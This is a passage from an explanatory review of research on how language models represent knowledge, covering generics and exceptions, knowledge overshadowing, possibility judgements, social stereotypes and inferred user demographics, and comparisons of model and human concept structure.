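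Roberts and colleagues gave six models a list of about half the birds that Rosch had used, then asked whether a given bird was on it. They did the same for nine other categories. When they correctly treated a bird as missing from the list, two models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less sure about typical birds than about unusual ones. The researchers compare this to searching a pack of cards, where a person could overlook a common card more easily than a strange one.

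The evidence is patchy. RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed no significant fan effect. Even Mistral and SOLAR didn't show it for birds that were on the list, presumably because a model can find those in the list. The researchers also left out low-probability answers, using a cut-off chosen after they had looked at the results. In a second experiment, modelled on Anderson's people and places, they again report a fan effect in Mistral and SOLAR.

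In both experiments, the items to remember were in the prompt, so the models retrieved them from that text rather than from their weights. The weights supplied only information about which birds are typical. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how models store separate facts about one subject.

### A penguin's ability to fly

Generics such as "birds can fly" allow exceptions, so they are a good test of whether a model can distinguish an exception from the rule. The table shows one property in several forms. The last column gives the answer a model would favour if it used only the link between birds and flying.

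| Form | Question | Right answer | Answer from the link alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Can birds fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Typical member | Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Exception | Can penguins fly? | No | Yes |
| Universal | Can all birds fly? | No | Yes |
| Temporary exception | Can a sparrow with a broken wing fly? | No | Yes |
| Unknown individual | Polly is a bird. Can Polly fly? | Probably | Yes |
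| Exceptional individual | Bob is a penguin. Can Bob fly? | No | Yes |

The plain question about penguins is a poor test because writers mention this exception so often that a model can learn it as a strong link of its own. The broken-wing case is harder to explain by stored facts of either kind, because few texts mention sparrows with broken wings. A model has to combine what it has learned about wings, injuries and flight.

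In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 to write about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics. Many of the exceptions resembled a bird that can't fly because its wing is broken. For "chapels are open to the public", for example, the system produced chapels that are closed for renovation. A second AI model filtered out false statements, but in a check of 500, about one in nine of those it accepted was false.

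People often stretch a generic statement, such as "ducks lay eggs", into a claim about every member of the group. They accept "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time, and on almost 20 per cent of trials even when they have just said that male ducks don't lay eggs. Language models made the same mistake when tested, and giving them exceptions did not entirely stop it. The models also concluded that an unknown bird could fly, as people would, but were less consistent about adjusting their conclusions after learning of an exception.

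The people in these experiments accepted "all ducks lay eggs" even though they had just stated that male ducks don't. They seem to have treated "all ducks" as if it meant "ducks". A model could likewise store the exception but misinterpret "all".

Models also change their answers about generics, such as "birds fly", without good reason. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, found that seven models responded inconsistently to such statements when the prompt added a supporting example ("owls fly") or something irrelevant ("lions have manes"). Mentioning lions would not change a stored record that birds fly, but it might change how a model reads that record.

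### What makes a generic acceptable

A more recent study measured how models weigh the evidence for a generic. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, began with a rule that Soo Hyun Ryu and colleagues had fitted to people's ratings in 2022:

*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

Here *A* is how acceptable the sentence is, from −3 to 3. Prevalence, *P*, is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. Cue validity, *C*, is how likely something with the property is to belong to the kind, from −3 to 3. With invented ratings, "mosquitoes carry malaria" might have a *P* of 10 and a *C* of 2, which gives an *A* of 0.71, so people should accept it. "Ducks are female" might have a *P* of 50 and a *C* of −1, which gives an *A* of −0.47, so people should reject it.

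Twelve models, including two trained to reason before answering, weighed prevalence against cue validity in roughly this way, though less clearly than people do. But the rule fails for some sentences. If "Canadians are right-handed" has a *P* of 90 and a *C* of −2, the rule gives 1.27, yet people reject the sentence. Most of the larger models reject it too, and nearly all the models rated right-handedness as not characteristic of Canadians.

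This reflects more than how many Canadians are right-handed, but it could still come from associations in text, since writers have little reason to mention Canadians and right-handedness together.

Leslie's theory predicts that people are more likely to accept the sentence about mosquitoes because malaria is a striking danger. The models rated malaria as striking, but this did not make them more likely to accept the sentence. Whether they accepted a sentence depended most on whether they judged it true. In six smaller models, the researchers found directions in the residual stream for prevalence, cue validity and truth. Pushing a model along any of these directions made it rate generics as more acceptable, and in almost every case the effect was much larger than that of a random push of the same size.

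### When common knowledge displaces rare knowledge

A model can also give a typical answer when the question rules it out. Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this overshadowing. The model associates "North Korea" so strongly with Kim that it in effect ignores "singer".

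To measure the effect, the researchers trained models from scratch on made-up sequences of tokens. Each experiment had a common group of sequences and a rare group, which shared most of their tokens but had different endings. In English, a common sequence might be "Happy New Year" and a rare one "Happy Groundhog Day". The common group overshadows the rare one if the model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The researchers divided the rate of this error by the rate at which the model completed the common sequences correctly, and called the result *R*.

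*R* rose with the logarithm of three quantities:

*R* = α log(*P* / *P*꜀)

*R* = β log(*L* / *L*꜀)

*R* = γ log(*S* / *S*꜀)

Here *P* is the number of common sequences divided by the number of rare ones, not prevalence as before. *L* is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinctive part. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, and only "singer" is distinctive, so *L* is 7. *S* is the size of the model. The other symbols are constants, and each equation holds when the remaining two quantities stay fixed.

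Because the law is logarithmic, *R* rises by the same amount each time the ratio of the common group to the rare one is multiplied by the same factor. To use invented figures, if *R* were 20 per cent when the common group was twice as large as the rare one, and 40 per cent when it was ten times as large, *R* would be 60 per cent when it was fifty times as large. The law can hold only within a range, because the formula gives negative rates when *P* is below *P*꜀ and rates above 100 per cent when *P* is large enough.

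Zhang and colleagues then used the fitted law to predict errors in models they had fine-tuned on ordinary language, such as questions about places and the order of events. On average, the predictions were off by 8 per cent of the true rate, or about four percentage points for a true rate of 50 per cent. This is good evidence that the balance of the training data drives these errors. The researchers built the original sequences from sampled tokens, so the errors on those sequences can't have come from one ending making more sense than another.

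Larger models showed more overshadowing in these experiments, although Saxe's theory suggests that a network with more capacity should separate exceptions better. Zhang and colleagues think larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and so generalise more from common patterns. The models they tested had at most 13 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in today's much larger ones.

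Individual cases from bigger models look similar. When asked a short question about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly answered that the cat had no chance of being alive. When a longer version described the rest of the apparatus, it answered 50 per cent, the usual answer for a cat that starts out alive. DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper with "scaling laws" in its title to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known one. Both mistakes are typical answers to slightly different questions, but we can't tell from a few chosen examples how often they occur.

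### Whether reasoning first helps

If a model works through a problem before answering, its reasoning might include the fact that Kim Jong Un isn't a singer. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Test | Llama 2, direct | Llama 2, reasoning | Mistral, direct | Mistral, reasoning |
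|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with an unusual ending | 28.8 | 30.1 | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Text that conflicts with what the model learned | 8.5 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 19.5 |
| Overshadowing questions about time | 41.4 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 37.0 |

Reasoning helped most when the prompt contained text that contradicted the model's training, possibly by giving the model more opportunity to use that text. It did not help with the overshadowing questions about time, perhaps because the common answer influenced the reasoning too. Both models date from 2023, and the researchers only prompted them to reason. Developers have since trained models to reason, and these may be better at catching a typical but wrong first guess.

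### Improbable and impossible

A model that learned only which words go together should have trouble telling rare events from impossible ones. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sentences about chilling a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (nonsense). By one estimate, all four kinds of sentence were about equally common in ordinary text, so a model could not sort them by frequency alone.

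The researchers recorded a model's vector at the full stop of each sentence. For a pair of categories, such as improbable and impossible, they subtracted one sentence's vector from its partner's and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a vector **v̄**. They then classified a new pair of sentences, with vectors **r**₁ and **r**₂, by checking whether **r**₁ · **v̄** or **r**₂ · **v̄** was larger.

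The researchers tested these directions on new kinds of sentence. Some described biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings. Others reordered the same words, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions were at least as accurate as the probability of the whole sentence for every distinction. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* gives an accuracy of about 85 per cent for the hardest distinctions, such as telling improbable events from impossible ones.

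The directions also matched people's uncertainty. The next table shows the share of people who called an event possible, alongside two predictions from a Gemma 2 model, one based on the directions and one on the probability of the sentence.

| Someone is about to... | People | Directions | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
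| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Counting which words occur together can't distinguish the teacher sentence from the laptop sentence, because both contain the same words. But a model could learn associations between features, as Hinton's network did. It could learn that buyers are people and that people clean solid things within reach. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the simplest associative view, that models link only words, but weak evidence against the view that they link features.

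This result also counts against the idea that models store knowledge as discrete records. A model is unlikely to have stored a fact about cleaning clouds, so it must have worked out the answer from more general knowledge. One model also learned coarse distinctions before fine ones during training. It separated nonsense from everything else first and the improbable from the impossible last, an order that resembles the one in Saxe's networks.

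It isn't clear exactly what the direction for "impossible" represents. It correlated with several of people's ratings, including how likely an event was, how easy it was to imagine and how grammatical the sentence was. Lepori and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that pushing a model along these directions changes what it writes.

### Accurate records and a biased reader

Bordalo and colleagues assume that people store accurate knowledge and distort it only when they retrieve it. If a model did the same, its mistakes would match the typical case even though its stored knowledge was accurate.

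Suppose one model has a separate record for penguins, which subtracts 2 from the log-odds that they can fly. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".) The process that reads the record also adds 3 because penguins are birds and most birds fly. The total is 1, so the model gives a 73 per cent probability that penguins can fly. Another model has no separate records, but its associations with "bird" add 3 and its associations with "penguin" subtract 2, so it gives the same answer. If the numbers also match for every other bird, no set of questions about whether birds can fly could distinguish the two models.

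The same difficulty applies when a model agrees with people. Abassy and colleagues point out that similar judgements don't show that the model reached them the way a person would.

Zhang and colleagues' method for reducing overshadowing shows that a model can have the right information and still answer wrongly. They hide the distinctive part of a question and see how probable the model makes each answer without it. They then score each answer *y* by

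log *p*(*y* | full question) − log *p*(*y* | question with that part hidden)

In the penguin example, hiding "penguin" leaves only "bird", so "yes" has a probability of 95 per cent. "Yes" then scores log(0.73/0.95), or about −0.26, and "no" scores log(0.27/0.05), or about 1.74 using the unrounded probabilities, so the method picks "no". The choice is limited to answers that the model already gave a reasonably high probability, so that subtracting doesn't favour absurd ones.

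This raised Llama 2's score on the overshadowing questions about time from 41.4 to 65.0 per cent, and Mistral's from 39.5 to 61.2 per cent, without further training. Many of the original errors therefore came from how the models combined what they had learned, not from missing knowledge.

However, the method would work equally well on both imaginary models. Subtracting the contribution from "bird" leaves −2 whether that value comes from a record or from a set of associations. Only a test of the models' internals, such as switching off the components that supply the −2, could distinguish the two models.

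## Stereotypes about groups of people

Developers train chat models not to express prejudice about groups of people, but have no reason to stop them from saying that birds fly. Social stereotypes are therefore a useful test of the claim that models store knowledge as associations. If a model learns "nurses are women" in the same way as "birds fly", similar measurements should detect both, and a model that no longer says that nurses are women may still associate nurses with women.

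### Flowers, insects and first names

Many of these measurements copy the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairing is reversed. On average, people are also faster when White people share a key with good things and Black people share one with bad things than when that pairing is reversed. Psychologists take these differences in speed as a sign of which things people associate with each other.

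Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced response times with similarities between word vectors. The vectors came from a version of GloVe trained on web text. Like word2vec, GloVe gives each word a single vector. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* explains that each vector is a point in a 300-dimensional space, where similar words lie close together.

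The cosine between two words' vectors, which is at most 1, measures how similar the words are. A word's association score is its average cosine with a set of pleasant words minus its average cosine with a set of unpleasant ones. With invented cosines:

| Word | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Tulip | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Wasp | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
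| Moth | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The flowers' scores add up to 0.5 and the insects' to −0.4, so the difference between the groups is 0.9. To test whether this could be due to chance, one can divide the same words into two equal groups in every possible way and recalculate the difference each time. Four words can be divided in only six ways, and one of them gives 0.9, so this example can't rule out chance. With eight words in each group, there are 12,870 possible divisions.

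*Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes the full set of ten tests, which substitute other words, such as men's and women's names. Caliskan and her co-authors found that the same vectors contained the harmless preference for flowers, biases about race and gender, and accurate information about how many men and women work in different careers.

Word vectors represent a prejudice and an employment statistic in the same way. This result was almost inevitable for GloVe, because it has nowhere to record the two separately. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) also objects that the score mixes explicit and implicit bias, so it measures neither properly.

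### What the stereotypes are about

A score from pleasant to unpleasant leaves out most of what a stereotype contains. Nicolas and Caliskan asked four language models about 87 social categories and found 14 dimensions in their replies, including morality, health, geography and family. Human stereotypes have the same dimensions, though how often some of them come up differs between people and models. The dimensions were also largely the same across the four models.

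The earlier study *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) separated two properties of a stereotype. Direction is whether a group seems, for example, competent or incompetent, and representativeness is how much of the stereotype is about competence. (This is not the ratio *R*(*t*) that Bordalo and colleagues call representativeness.) Suppose a model describes engineers as clever, skilled, precise and quiet, and musicians as talented, expressive, moody and poor. Both groups seem competent, but three of the four words about engineers are about competence, compared with only one of the four about musicians.

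The real replies from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had this pattern. Engineers and musicians got similar scores for the direction of competence, but the model used more competence words for engineers. Across all categories, direction explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6 per cent for competence. How competent a group seemed predicted how positively the model rated the group, but only when competence made up a large part of the stereotype.

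We would expect this if links vary in strength, since a strongly linked trait comes up more often. But it is weak evidence against separate records, because a record for engineers could list more abilities than a record for musicians.

### Counting reasoning tokens

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, tried to find a closer equivalent to the original test's response times. They counted the tokens in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before answering. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

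Each prompt listed the words for every category and gave a rule, such as always putting men under "career" and women under "family". It then asked where one word, such as "Steve", belonged. The other condition reversed the rule. In the researchers' illustration, a model uses 64 reasoning tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family". They ran ten tests, with 20 wordings of the question, and collected nearly 13,000 answers from each of three of the models.

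Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used more tokens in most of the tests when the rule went against the usual association. The fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the reverse on race and gender. Lee and Lai think stereotypical pairings triggered its safety training, which made it reason for longer. On three less sensitive tests, Claude followed the same pattern as the other models. If their explanation is right, Claude's associations about people may be much like its other associations, but extra training affects how it handles them.

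All of o3-mini's token counts were multiples of 64, which suggests they were rounded up, so true counts of 64 and 65 would appear as 64 and 128. Lee and Lai argue that this matters little because the differences were large and the rounding affected both conditions.

It is harder to say what a high count means. In Lai (2026), in *When AI Hesitates*, he describes it as the amount of effort the model spends. That is reasonable as a statement about computation, since a model has to do more of it to produce more tokens. But a model could use the extra tokens for several things:

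- It might be overcoming an association. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, found that a reasoning model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, and tends to reason for too long when its later steps contradict that guess. For Steve, the guess would be "career".
- It might be checking an unusual instruction, as a person might reread a sentence that seems to contain a misprint.
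- It might be considering whether the task is offensive, which is roughly what Lee and Lai suspect of Claude.

Extra tokens are evidence of an association only if the model used them to overcome it, and the token count doesn't distinguish this from the other two explanations. Reading the reasoning might help, but the text may not reflect what the model is doing. In *Position* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that treating these tokens as human-like thoughts is dangerous. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the researcher William Merrill says there is no guarantee that the reasoning "has to be meaningful in any sense".

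The comparison with people is also loose, because the original test makes people respond too quickly to deliberate, while reasoning tokens are the closest thing a model has to deliberation.

In earlier tests, models had to place names such as Julia and Ben next to words such as "home" and "work", and even those trained to avoid bias favoured the stereotypical pairings. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason first reduced such bias by up to 91 per cent in some settings, and affected social and non-social associations differently. Reasoning doesn't alter a model's weights, so these effects come from a change in how the model uses what it has stored.

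### Guesses about the user

A chat model can also fill in missing details about the person it is talking to. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with the models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Some users began by stating their age, gender, race or social class. All users then asked for advice over six rounds, mentioning foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were neutral or typical of some group.

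To find out what a model had inferred, the researchers added a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and used a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's vectors. They had trained the classifier on introductions in which users either stated their group or gave no information.

When users didn't give their race but mentioned things such as miso soup, the classifier read "Asian" from Gemma in 98.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 7.4 per cent for neutral topics. In Llama the share rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. When asked directly about the user's race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of answers. But when a user who had never mentioned a race asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

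Stating one's group helped, but it did not always override the stereotype. For several kinds of user, including white and non-binary users, the classifier read the stereotyped group from Gemma more often than the stated group. Llama was less affected, though the classifier still read the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations.

A model that adds up evidence might change its conclusion about a user's gender because he likes designing clothes, whereas a program that stored his gender in its own field would not. As an invented example, suppose "I am a man" adds 4 to the log-odds that the user is male, and each stereotypically female hobby subtracts 1. After six such hobbies the total is −2, a probability of 12 per cent that he is male. The same kind of sum can lead a model to place an obscure Italian amphitheatre in France.

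The classifier may overstate these inferences, because the added sentence invites the model to guess and the classifier was not trained on later rounds of conversations. Even when the topics were neutral, it came to classify users talking to Gemma and Llama as children, though nothing in the conversation suggested this. However, the researchers also measured the probability of each group's name as the next word, and again found significant effects of stereotypes.

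They then added the classifier's direction for the stated group to the residual stream. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was the most probable in more than 77 per cent of cases, and in every case for many groups. Pushing the model towards "no information" mostly failed when users had not stated a group. Answers to indirect questions, such as the request for a festival story, mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Perhaps the models cannot represent the user's race as unknown, or the classifier may have learned a poor direction for "no information".

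Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, found similar directions for gender, race and class in four other models. They trained classifiers on statements such as "I'm a woman", then applied them to users who mentioned only a name, a job or a taste. In the three larger models, ranking occupations by the gender the classifiers inferred gave a similar order to ranking them by the real share of women, with rank correlations from 0.79 to 0.87. For class and wages, the correlations were lower, from 0.40 to 0.70.

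One of the four models, OLMo 2 1B, has public training data, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could count how often that text describes women in each job. The counts had a correlation of 0.80 with the gender the classifier read from the model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that this doesn't prove the text caused the association, but learning from word patterns would produce this result for jobs, as it would for birds.

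### Trying to remove a stereotype

If a model stored a stereotype in a few components dedicated to it, switching those components off should remove the stereotype. D'Souza's thesis, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), tested this on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B using StereoSet, a collection of sentences that can end in a stereotype, its opposite or something unrelated.

D'Souza first looked for activations in GPT-2 that were much higher for the stereotyped ending. Some were hundreds of thousands of times higher, but a ratio can be that large simply because the lower activation is close to zero. Switching off the top 100 of each type, one at a time, reduced the stereotype's likelihood by an average of at most 0.03 per cent. The largest single reduction was also small, though the thesis gives it as 0.71 per cent in a table and 2.38 per cent in the text.

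In a second experiment, D'Souza trained a classifier to distinguish stereotyped sentences from their opposites using the outputs of the models' attention heads. It was right about 73 per cent of the time for GPT-2 and 80 per cent for Llama, and removing about 5 per cent of its input values reduced its accuracy to chance. But switching off the most important values in the models themselves barely changed the models' behaviour. Llama preferred the stereotyped sentence 58.2 per cent of the time before the change and 57.7 per cent after it, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

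D'Souza concludes that stereotypes are spread redundantly through the model, as Shone and Dunlap found for many facts. That is plausible, but the experiments may instead have removed the wrong parts of the model. A classifier given only GPT-2's initial codes for the words, before any layer had processed them, did about as well as the one that used the attention heads. Both classifiers may have learned that "dirty" is a more common ending for a stereotype than "clean", which has little to do with how the model links either word to a group.

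The thesis also calls these activations neurons, but they are single numbers in the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers, not the MLP neurons that Cammarata and others studied. It cites work by Yang and colleagues in which suppressing a few attention heads did reduce measured bias without much damage to the model. The failure to remove stereotypes is therefore only weak evidence that they have no particular location.

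### Exaggerated and flattened groups

Bordalo and colleagues' formula predicts that people exaggerate real differences between groups. If an occupation is 80 per cent women and the rest of the workforce is half women, the formula with θ set to 1 predicts that people will believe the occupation is 94 per cent women. A model that stored stereotypes of this kind should also exaggerate real differences.

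Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's correlations can't show whether a model exaggerates the differences between occupations, because they compare only the order of the occupations. If three jobs are 30, 50 and 70 per cent women and a model puts them at 5, 50 and 95 per cent, it greatly exaggerates the differences, but its rank correlation is still a perfect 1.

A model can also portray members of a group as more alike than they are. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson reported this in 2025 after studying four models, 16 demographic identities and 3,200 human participants. When the models answered questions as members of a group, their answers varied less than people's did. For some groups, the answers were also closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what members wrote about themselves. The researchers attribute these results to training, which rewards likely answers rather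 than a full range of them. They add that training text seldom comes with information about who wrote it, so a model learns about a group partly from what others write.

A model can describe every member of a group the same way even if it has stored accurate information about how they vary, so uniform answers don't prove that it stores only a typical member. For a job in which 80 per cent of the people are women, a model might give "woman" a probability of 80 per cent. If it always picks the most likely word, every character it invents for that job will be a woman. To find out whether uniform answers come from exaggerated information or from the way the model picks words, researchers would need to compare its probabilities with the real shares for each group.

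### Having an association and acting on it

Someone tried an informal version of this in August 2026 with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The test used few prompts and did little to rule out other explanations, but the models were much newer than those in most of the studies above.

When asked for the first fictional character that came to mind for various jobs, the models mostly chose men as surgeons and chief executives and women as nurses. In a story, a character called José earned about $42,000 and one called Wei earned about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed that both earned $4,000 a month. In all forty replies about chest symptoms, the models advised taking the symptoms seriously, whatever name the user gave.

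In another case, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school to Gemini, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating a flat. Gemini's advice on what salary to ask for differed by only about 2 per cent between the two, but it later estimated that the first user earned $800,000 to $1 million and the second about $85,000.

The models did act on such cues when recommending books. They suggested more romances when a request had a smiling emoji and exclamation marks, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. The emoji could have had this effect without the models guessing the person's gender, since it also suggests a lighter mood. The tester guessed that training after the initial stage leaves the associations in place but changes when a model may use them, so that they affect answers about tastes but not about pay or medical care.

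A more formal study also found little sign of the expected stereotypes. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had models choose between pairs of candidates in decisions such as promotions and loans. Most models chose women slightly more often than men, and differences between ethnic groups were tiny or absent. Most also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

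Career advice fits the pattern less neatly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 refused over 98 per cent of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its stored notes about a user mentioned sports associated with men, it recommended a stereotypically male job 82.7 per cent of the time. The paper's text gives 62.5 per cent as the equivalent figure for sports associated with women, but its chart caption implies that this is the share of stereotypically female jobs, which would leave 37.5 per cent for male ones. Under either reading, the advice depended on the sport.

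The results needn't conflict, because GPT-5 is older than the models in the informal test and choosing between two jobs is a different task from naming a salary. Gemini estimated the users' incomes only after it had given its advice, when the tester asked, so the salary test doesn't show whether it had already inferred them without saying so or inferred them only in response to the question.

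## How close models are to people, and why

Models and people make some of the same mistakes, such as accepting that all ducks lay eggs. A few shared mistakes don't show that their knowledge is alike, so researchers also compare how people and models organise many concepts.

### Comparing two sets of similarities

A person's concept of a robin depends on the activity of brain cells, and a model's depends on vectors of several thousand numbers, so nobody can compare the two item by item. Representational similarity analysis compares the relations between concepts instead. The researcher makes one table of how similar people find each pair of items and another of how similar the model's vectors are, then calculates the correlation between the tables. With three items, each table has only three different entries. Invented ones might be:

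| Pair | People's table | Model's table |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Robin and aeroplane | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Penguin and aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The correlation is high, at 0.87, mostly because people and the model agree that two birds are more alike than a bird and an aeroplane. But people think the robin is more like an aeroplane than the penguin is, presumably because the robin flies, and the model's ratings put the two birds in the opposite order. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the entries, is 0.5. A high correlation in a real study can hide the same sort of disagreement.

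### Where they match

Many studies collect similarity judgments by showing people three items and asking which is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third item changes which features of the other two matter. Tomato and milk go together if the third item is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine.

From enough of these choices, researchers can work out a short list of numbers, **x**, for each object. The probability that people pair objects *i* and *j* and reject *k* is

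*e*^(**x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ) / [*e*^(**x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ) + *e*^(**x**ᵢ · **x**ₖ) + *e*^(**x**ⱼ · **x**ₖ)]

Suppose a tomato scores 1 for food and 0 for drink, milk and wine each score 1 for food and 2 for drink, and a table scores 0 for both. Given a tomato, milk and a table, people would then pair the tomato with the milk 58 per cent of the time. If wine replaced the table, they would pair the milk with the wine 96 per cent of the time.

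In 2025, Du and colleagues used this method to compare people with ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). They used 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects to calculate 66 numbers per object for people and for each model. The models' numbers closely matched the human ones. They also matched activity in brain areas that respond mainly to certain kinds of thing, such as faces or places.

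*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for the 66 human dimensions, including "food-related", "metallic or artificial", "red" and "feminine (stereotypical)". So people seem to use at least one social stereotype even when they sort everyday objects. The method describes each object by how much it has of each property, which looks more like a stereotype than a record, but it would produce such a description from any set of choices, even if people had made them by looking up separate facts.

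People often disagree about which of three things is the odd one out, and this limits how well anything can predict their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that people agree about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Similarities taken from a language model predicted people's choices less accurately than that.

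Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, compared neurons instead of whole vectors. For each concept, such as "cat", they looked for neurons in Pythia models whose firing distinguished sentences about that concept from other sentences. They measured the overlap between two concepts' sets of neurons by dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. If "cat" had 100 such neurons, "dog" had 80, and 60 were in both sets, the overlap would be 60/120, or 0.5.

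Across 1,000 pairs of words, this overlap had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.79 with people's similarity ratings, depending on model size. Agreement between people was 0.84. Vectors from the models' final layer had a correlation of 0.25 or less with the ratings.

The neurons also reflected categories. In the largest model, 42 per cent of the neurons that responded to all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" also responded to "animal". For furniture, the figure was 70 per cent. In comparison groups, it was mostly under 10 per cent.

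The associative view predicts this, since related concepts share neurons. Part of the overlap may come from the sentences, though, because a description of a cat probably contains the word "animal" and may well mention dogs. Fedzechkina and her co-authors also measured only when neurons fire, and did not switch them off to see which facts the model then gets wrong.

Free association compares links between words more directly. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave about 12,000 words to Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku. To match an existing collection of people's answers, they asked for the first three associations with each word and repeated the question 100 times. They then linked each word to its associates to build one network for each model and one for people.

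To test the networks, they simulated spreading activation, the process that Collins and Loftus proposed for human memory. People recognise "nurse" as a word faster after reading "doctor" than after reading "doctrine", so activating "doctor" in each network should send more activation to "nurse" than activating "doctrine" does. For 50 target words, the correlation between activation and people's response times was −0.61 to −0.66 in the models' networks and about the same, −0.63, in the human network.

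Yet the models' networks were very different from the human one. Among the words that a model's network and the human one both contained, the model's lacked 69 to 84 per cent of the human links. Haiku gave about 15,000 different responses, compared with about 117,000 from people. The response-time test is evidently too coarse to detect these differences. It compares obviously related words, such as "deer" and "doe", with unrelated ones, such as "spontaneous" and "doe", and a small fraction of the human links is enough to distinguish the two. An ordinary explanation for the greater variety of human responses is that they came from thousands of people with different lives, while each model answered from one set of weights.

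### Where they differ

If people have a stable set of concepts, different ways of asking about them should give similar results. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee et al., 2023) tested this with 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. A group of Belgians, answering in Dutch, listed the features of each item. Two groups of Americans answered in English. One chose which of two items was more like a third, and the other rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

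The researchers turned each set of answers into a map in which similar items lie close together. They then rotated and rescaled one map to fit another as closely as possible and measured how much of the variation in distances the two maps shared, with 1 being a perfect match. They did the same for GPT-3.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and choices | 0.96 | 0.72 |
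| Feature lists and ratings | 0.84 | Less than 0.5 |
| Choices and ratings | 0.72 | Less than 0.5 |

Some of GPT-3's individual maps were quite close to the human ones. Its feature lists, for instance, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in people's. But GPT-3's maps did not match one another, mainly because of the ratings. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on a common core of concepts in all these tasks, while a transformer builds a word's meaning from the surrounding text each time and may have no such core.

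On this account, GPT-3 rebuilds its knowledge to suit each question even more than people do. That would support the associative view but weaken the comparison with people. Alternatively, GPT-3 may have had stable knowledge but been poor at giving numerical ratings. The human results also benefited from averaging, because ten people rated each pair, while GPT-3 seems to have rated each pair only once. The 30 items came from only two broad groups, and GPT-3 is now an old model.

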